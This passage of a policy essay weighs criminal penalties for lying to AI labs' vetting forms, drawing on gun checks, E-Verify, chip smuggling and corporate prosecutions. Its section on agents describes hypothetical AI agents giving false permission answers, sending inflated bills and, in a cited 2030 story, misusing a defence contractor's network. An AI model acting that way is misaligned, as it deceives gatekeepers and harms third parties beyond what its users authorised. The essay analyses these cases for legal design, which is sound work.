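| Gun buyer, to a dealer | Criminal record | Signed form | Federal prosecutors and some states | 12 federal prosecutions for 112,090 denials in fiscal year 2017 | Nearly always |
| Customer, to a bank | Identity | Application and every payment | Federal prosecutors | More than two dozen people charged over the TD Bank schemes | Usually |
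| Chip buyer, to an exporter | Whether the company exists, but not where the chips will end up | Certificates, invoices and shipping records | Federal prosecutors and BIS | Five American cases over Nvidia equipment, with 14 defendants | Often not |
| Customer, to a cloud provider | How much computing power it uses | Usage and billing records | BIS, mainly against operators and suppliers | The rule dates from November 2026 | Often not |
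| Company officer, to investors and the auditor | Very little | Signed certificate and the company's books | The SEC and federal prosecutors | Under five SEC certification cases a year | Nearly always |
| User, to an AI lab | Identity, and whether an employer exists | Application and, for vetted users, activity data | Federal prosecutors, under general fraud law | No appeals court decision so far | Depends on the country |
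| AI developer, to an evaluator or regulator | Whether two models are identical | Safety reports and internal test results | State authorities and the European Commission | One known lawsuit, partly about safety statements | Nearly always |

Being easy to find doesn't mean a liar will be prosecuted. Gun buyers and finance chiefs are the easiest people in the table to find, but prosecutors seldom charge them over the lie alone. They have put far more effort into chip smugglers, even though they may never arrest some of them, because hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers went to China. Similarly, prosecutors charged hundreds of straw buyers and gun traffickers but hardly anyone who lied and left the shop without a gun.

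### The expected penalty

Economists measure a legal threat by its expected penalty, which is the sentence multiplied by the chance of receiving it:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × chance of being charged × chance of being convicted × sentence

Each chance assumes the previous step has happened. For people who fail the FBI's check, the chance of being caught is 100 percent, because being denied counts as being caught. The ATF referred about 11 percent of the 2017 denials to its field divisions, and prosecutors charged about one in 1,060 of the referred cases.

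Suppose that courts convicted all 12 defendants and gave each the ten-year maximum. The total would be 120 years, or roughly nine hours in prison for each of the 112,090 denials. The maximum fine stated on the form is $250,000, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *In triplicate, please* (2018). If each defendant also received that fine, the expected fine would be about $27 per denial. Ten years is a high assumption. If each defendant had received 18 months, like the woman in *Scheidt*, the expected sentence would have been under an hour and a half per denial.

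Raising the maximum to 20 years would add at most another nine hours to the expected penalty. Prosecuting more people would increase it much more. One state that followed up its denials reported about 470 convictions from 1,900 referrals, or about one in four. If federal courts convicted the same share of the cases that reached ATF field divisions, and each person served one year, the expected penalty would be about ten days.

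It would also mean more than 3,000 convictions a year. *Thousands Lie To Try And Buy A Gun* (New, 2019) reports that prosecutors in the federal court district that covers Dallas brought one case of lying to buy a gun in 2017 and four in 2018. The ATF said it lacked the resources to investigate every denied purchase.

The nine-hour figure is a rough measure. Some denied buyers told the truth, and others did not know they were barred. Leaving these buyers out would raise the expected penalty for each lie. Counting the straw buyers who lied and passed the check would lower it, perhaps by a lot, but nobody knows how many there are.

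The calculation also leaves out everyone who read the warning and didn't try. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin makes a similar point about arrest rates, which cannot measure the risk that kept people from committing a crime at all. Few buyers know the official figures, so a first-time buyer may think the FBI prosecutes everyone it catches, though a trafficker probably knows it doesn't.

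### Certainty and severity

People do not seem to respond equally to a one-in-ten chance of ten years in prison and a certain sentence of one year, though the formula treats them as the same threat. Durlauf and Nagin use this equivalence to ask which mix of likelihood and length of punishment a government should choose.

In Richmond, Virginia, Project Exile sent people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer. Researchers compared adult with juvenile homicide arrests, and Richmond with similar cities, and found no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offenders face far harsher courts once they turn 18, but a careful study found no measurable drop in offending at that age. Threats of much shorter punishment sometimes worked better. In a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines, the imminent prospect of even a short time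 in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

Harsher sentences do have some effect. Californians one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar offenders, though the researchers thought the prison costs probably far outweighed the benefit. Nagin concludes that lengthening already long sentences deters little, and that the chance of being caught matters more than the punishment.

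Tyler (2025) also ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity third. Nagin is less sure about speed, partly because someone facing prison might rationally prefer to get it over with.

Most of this research concerns street crime and police patrols, so it may not fully apply to lies on forms. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply but frauds were less affected. The risk of arrest may matter less to people who lie on paper.

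Nagin also distinguishes between police who catch offenders afterwards and police who act as "sentinels", whose presence prevents crime. In one randomised experiment, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime cut calls about crime by 6 to 13 percent. A gatekeeper who checks an answer before handing over the goods is a sentinel too. The FBI's check stopped most prohibited buyers at the counter, although hardly any went to prison. For an AI lab, a reviewer who phones the hospital would therefore probably prevent more harm than a longer maximum sentence, and the applicant would learn the result within days.

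### Borrowed identities

A gatekeeper's check does little good if the applicant presents somebody else's identity. American employers have had to inspect new employees' documents since 1986. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification* (2016), convincing forgeries undermined the process. The government then developed E-Verify, an online system that compares the details an employer enters with official records.

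Westat, a research firm, evaluated E-Verify's cases from September 2007 to June 2008. It found that the system wrongly cleared about 54 percent of unauthorised workers, mainly because of identity fraud using records that matched but belonged to someone else, according to FCW's *E-Verify fails to catch half of unauthorized workers, study reveals* (2010).

Those wrong approvals made up about 3 percent of all cases, which implies that about 6 percent of the people checked were unauthorised workers. A system can therefore handle nearly every case correctly and still miss half the people it exists to stop. In 2025 testimony to a House committee, Jenks reported that E-Verify had confirmed 97.8 percent of cases virtually instantly. That figure would include any worker who passed using a borrowed identity.

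Westat's 54 percent figure is old, and E-Verify now matches photographs for some documents. But in 2021 the department's inspector general still made ten recommendations for improvement, some of them on identity checks (DHS OIG 2021). The auditors found that E-Verify did not compare photographs on driving licences, which most people present, and that it had cleared about 280,000 non-citizens in 2019 without photo matching. Judicial Watch's *DHS’s E-Verify Authorizes Thousands of Illegal Immigrants to Work in U.S* cites these findings to support its headline, but the 280,000 are people whose photographs the system did not check, and many may have had the right to work.

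AI labs can request a live selfie, which makes it harder to use a stranger's documents. It does not stop a willing person from passing the check and handing over the account, as a straw buyer does with a gun. A penalty for lying works better against such a person than against a thief with a stolen passport, because the lab has a true name and a matching face. The offence would need to cover people who knowingly verify an account for somebody else. Many of them would be students or casual workers doing it for a small fee, so even a modest risk of prosecution might deter them.

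### Honest answers that stop being true

An applicant who describes his plans truthfully and later changes them has not lied on the application, and he is unlikely to obey a duty to report the change.

A lab could more usefully ask a tester to name the system and the person who authorised the test each time he starts on a new target, instead of asking once whether he will always have permission. He would then be stating present facts, and to commit a crime later he would usually have to lie at that point.

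People stop reading forms that appear too often. A tester who works on 30 systems a week will start clicking through them, and a jury may reasonably doubt that the thirtieth click was a deliberate lie. It would make more sense to require the form only before the most dangerous kinds of work, such as writing an exploit for a live system.

### Liars abroad and gatekeepers who help them

If police cannot arrest someone, the chance of punishment is close to zero, and a longer sentence makes almost no difference. But foreign liars often need a helper nearer the gatekeeper. In the chip cases, American prosecutors have been able to reach an outside broker and the owner of a company near Los Angeles, but not the Chinese customers. An offence that covered the helper who supplies an address, a company or a verified account would work against some foreign schemes even if nobody arrested the people who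 paid for them.

Where there is no helper, the gatekeeper or the government can still cut off access, but losing access matters little to a hacker who needed only one exploit and already has it.

When a gatekeeper wants the lie to succeed, the penalty has to reach the business itself. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* discusses a prosecution that shows how hard this can be. In 2014 the Justice Department charged FedEx over deliveries for online pharmacies that sold controlled drugs without valid prescriptions, alleging that it kept shipping after repeated official warnings. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt regularly with FedEx and had never told it to stop.

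Prosecutors did better against Backpage, a website known for prostitution advertisements. Its staff had reworded illegal advertisements and coached customers on how to get them past the site's own rules. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. Unlike FedEx, which had treated the pharmacies like its other customers, Backpage had shaped its service around the illegal trade.

An AI lab that approved nearly every application would be more like FedEx, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that it intended to help criminals. A regulator's fine would be more practical for this kind of carelessness than a charge of helping the criminals, because the regulator would not have to show that anyone wanted the crime to happen. A salesman who told an applicant which job title to write on the form would be more like Backpage's staff.

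### Models that come without a form

Someone who downloads an openly released model and runs it on his own computer answers no questions, so he tells no lie. He may also leave little trace. *How to Count AIs* tells a story set in 2030 in which a household's AI assistants use a group of cheap open-source agents to improve the internet connection, and the agents end up using a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, the open-source agents no longer exist and no one can say which AI made the decision.

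E-Verify has a similar gap. Only 14 percent of American employers used it in June 2025, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification*, so a worker who expects to fail the check can look for a job with an employer that doesn't use it.

Lying to a lab gains someone only the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best one available without answering questions. If an open model could write the same exploit, punishing the lie would add almost no protection. If open models lagged by a year, the penalty would help preserve that delay, which hospitals could use to fix the weaknesses that the restricted model had found. Very large open models also need more computing power than most people own, so some users would still have to rent it and answer a cloud provider's questions.

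### Declarations that AI agents complete

AI agents can now fill in forms, which makes it harder to say who knew that an answer was false. Suppose a man tells his agent to get him access to a lab's security model. The agent answers yes to the question about permission to test, because that answer is likely to succeed, and submits the application without the man ever seeing the question.

Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives a similar example. ("Scienter" is the legal term for a guilty state of mind.) A struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise income without breaking the law, and the agent starts sending the government inflated bills. The article argues that nobody committed the fraud "knowingly and willfully". Poor supervision would at most be negligence, and a company's criminal guilt usually depends on what particular employees intended.

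A recent case bears on who is acting when an AI agent uses a website. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon obtained an injunction against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned it, holding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court left that ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

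The ruling gives some support to treating an agent's application as the user's own. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided a new question on the facts before it. The court noted that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), so an agent that worked for days without instructions might lead to a different result. The court was also deciding who had used Amazon's computers, and a person can use a computer without knowing that a statement sent from it is false.

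Contract law is further along. A user can authorise an agent expressly, or by repeatedly letting it do the same kind of task, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*. He may also be bound if he knowingly accepts the benefits of something the agent did without authority. A lab could therefore probably enforce its terms against the man whose agent lied. His criminal liability would depend on what he knew:

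- If he read the answer and approved it, he told the lie himself.
- If he told the agent to write whatever would get him in and not to show him, prosecutors could argue that he deliberately avoided the truth, which courts often treat as knowledge.
- If he never considered that there would be a question, he committed no offence when the agent applied. If he later discovers the answer and keeps using the access, only a duty to correct it would make him a criminal.

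Labs can design the form to reduce doubtful cases. Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* advises developers to make agents show terms to the user and log his consent. A lab could do more by putting the declaration at a step that a person normally has to complete, such as the selfie or the physical security key. The applicant would see a short list of the answers and confirm that he had read them. If he confirmed without reading them, he would be making a false statement himself.

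Companies also need to be able to tell which agent did what. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' internal controls while AI agents may be posting accounting entries through shared accounts. Blycha and colleagues add that current technical protocols can show that an agent was authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A lab that accepts applications from agents would need to record whose agent each one was.

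### Charging the lie to punish something else

Prosecutors sometimes charge a lie because they cannot prove the crime that interests them. The famous precedent is Al Capone's 1931 conviction for tax offences instead of bootlegging or murder. Richman and Stuntz (2005), in *Al Capone's Revenge*, argue that critics who focus on unfairness to the defendant, as most do, overlook a larger harm. When prosecutors charge a murderer with murder, voters learn what happened and whether the police did their job. A tax charge hides much of this. It also gives other criminals a reason to pay their taxes rather than to stop running illegal breweries.

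The same could happen with AI. If a hacker planned to shut down a hospital and prosecutors charged him only with lying on a form, the public might think the government was making a fuss over paperwork. Other hackers might conclude they needed a better cover story. The gun laws had this weakness until Congress made straw purchasing a separate offence.

Richman and Stuntz do not want to abolish such prosecutions, though. Offences such as perjury and false statements are too common for the authorities to punish every one, but punishing none would invite more. Choosing defendants whom investigators already suspect of something worse takes little effort and makes it less likely that a harmless person goes to prison. That reasoning supports occasional prosecutions of people who lie to labs, provided that prosecutors also charge the attack when they can prove it.

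Griffin (2009), in *Criminal Lying, Prosecutorial Power, and Social Meaning*, focuses on lies that suspects tell federal investigators. Griffin argues that some charges for these lies punish people for failing to help investigate themselves, and that prosecutors can in effect create the crime by asking the question. Because many people find a defensive lie understandable, such cases may also make the government less credible and people less willing to comply voluntarily.

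Punishing lies on an application form is fairer than punishing lies in a surprise interview. The applicant starts the exchange, has time to read the warning and can leave without answering, and the lab needs the answer to make a real decision. But Griffin's objection would apply in full if police suspected someone and asked a lab to send him extra questions, hoping he would lie. Griffin wants courts to take materiality more seriously by asking whether the questioning was a pretext, whether it induced the lie and whether the lie could have done any harm. A statute could codify some of this by covering only questions that a lab asks all applicants for the same capability.

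### Privacy and mistakes

Checking answers requires personal information, and a lab that keeps passports and employers' names has a file that thieves and governments may want. But a lab may be able to check answers without being handed any records. E-Verify tells an employer only whether the details match, according to NumbersUSA (2023), a group that campaigns for lower immigration. The European Union's digital identity system could go further, with electronic attestations that could state that one person may spend up to €100 on behalf of another, according to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting*. A hospital could presumably issue one stating that a tester may attack its network until 30 June. The lab would not need the tester's employment contract, and his AI agent could present the attestation for him.

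Such checks can only confirm facts that somebody has recorded, and the records are sometimes wrong. In 2010 E-Verify initially rejected about 0.3 percent of authorised workers, down from 0.7 percent in 2005, according to USCIS, the agency that runs it. Even such small rates can cost people their jobs, according to testimony published in December 2025 by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. At 0.3 percent, a check would initially reject 3,000 of every million honest applicants.

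Final refusals are fewer but have a higher error rate. USCIS reports that about 176,000 of the 191,000 people who received one in 2009 were unauthorised, so about 15,000 were authorised to work. A lab should therefore ask again after a mismatch, and a prosecutor should never treat one as proof of a lie.

### Prosecuting the person who tested the system

In 2013 Kevin Brewer, a British businessman, wanted to show how easily anyone could put false details on the official company register. He created John Vincent Cable Services Ltd, listed the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director, and wrote to Cable to explain. In 2016 he did it again with the names of James Cleverly, a member of parliament, and Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister responsible for the register.

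The government prosecuted Kevin Brewer for filing false information under section 1112 of the Companies Act 2006. He pleaded guilty, and the court fined him £1,602 and ordered him to pay more than £10,400 in costs (Stubley, 2018, *Companies House lambasted for trumpeting conviction of fraud whistleblower Kevin Brewer*). Companies House, the agency that runs the company register, believed he was the first company director prosecuted for this offence (Kingsley Napley, 2018, *Falling Foul of False Filings*).

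Someone had registered a company with a director whose name was Italian for "the chicken thief" and whose occupation was listed as "fraudster". By October 2017, the government had taken no action against those responsible. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, reported that Companies House had six people policing the register.

Companies House answered that Brewer had ignored a warning before setting up the second fake company. This counts against him, since he knew by then that he was breaking the law. But he was also unusually easy to catch, because he had told the government and a national newspaper what he had done. An agency that has few investigators and wants to look tough will be tempted to prosecute the people who come forward.

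The case may have discouraged others from testing the register. Even before his conviction, Italian journalists who tried to register a company at 10 Downing Street in a mafia boss's name stopped before paying the £12 fee because they didn't want to break the law. AI labs need this kind of testing more than Companies House did, since their vetting programmes are new and few outsiders can see how well they work.

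### Drafting choices

Experience with these regimes suggests four choices for anyone drafting an offence of lying to an AI lab, concerning the questions, the required state of mind, researchers and records.

Questions should ask for facts that somebody other than the applicant could confirm. An applicant can answer "Do you have permission to test this system?" with a one-word lie. "Who gave you written permission, on what date and for which systems?" takes an honest tester another minute to answer, but a liar has to invent a person whom investigators can look for. Precise wording also leaves less room for the kind of true but misleading answer that saved Patrick Thompson from his conviction for lying to a bank. Even a question about purpose can be made more factual by asking for the client, the system and the dates of the work.

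The crime should require knowledge, including deliberate blindness to the truth. Section 1112 in Britain also covers people who file false information recklessly. That standard would make it easier to convict a man who lets his AI agent write anything, and American state prosecutors have complained that it is hard to prove what denied gun buyers knew. But it could also lead to the conviction of a hospital tester who relied too readily on her manager. Recklessness would be a better basis for civil fines or loss of access, because neither sends anyone to prison for a mistake. Mondaq's article raises the possibility of lowering or dropping the mental requirement for some crimes involving AI agents. Doing so for an offence that consists of a lie would punish people who had not lied.

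A research exception should protect people who give a false answer only to test the lab's checks. It needs conditions, because otherwise any hacker could claim to be a researcher. The law could require the tester to notify the lab or a public body beforehand in a sealed, dated message, report the result within a few days, use no real person's identity without consent, and do nothing with the access except show that he had it. Brewer would have met some of these conditions but not the one on identities. Journalists would need the same protection, and so would evaluators who use ordinary-looking accounts to check whether a lab's public model matches the one they tested. Without an exception, the offence would also be easier to challenge as a limit on speech.

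Finally, the lab should have to keep the exact wording of each question, the answer, the time, the result of the identity check, and whether a person or an agent completed the form. It need not keep the passport image. Records can also show what a lab itself knew. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) describes a state law that requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal reports about catastrophic risk. If a company's public statements were more reassuring than those summaries, investors could use the summaries to argue that the company knew its statements were false.

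It would be sensible for labs to keep applications for at least five years, because prosecutors generally have that long to bring a federal charge. Labs also revise their forms often, and if a lab kept only the latest version, a prosecutor in 2030 could not show a jury what question an applicant had answered in 2027.
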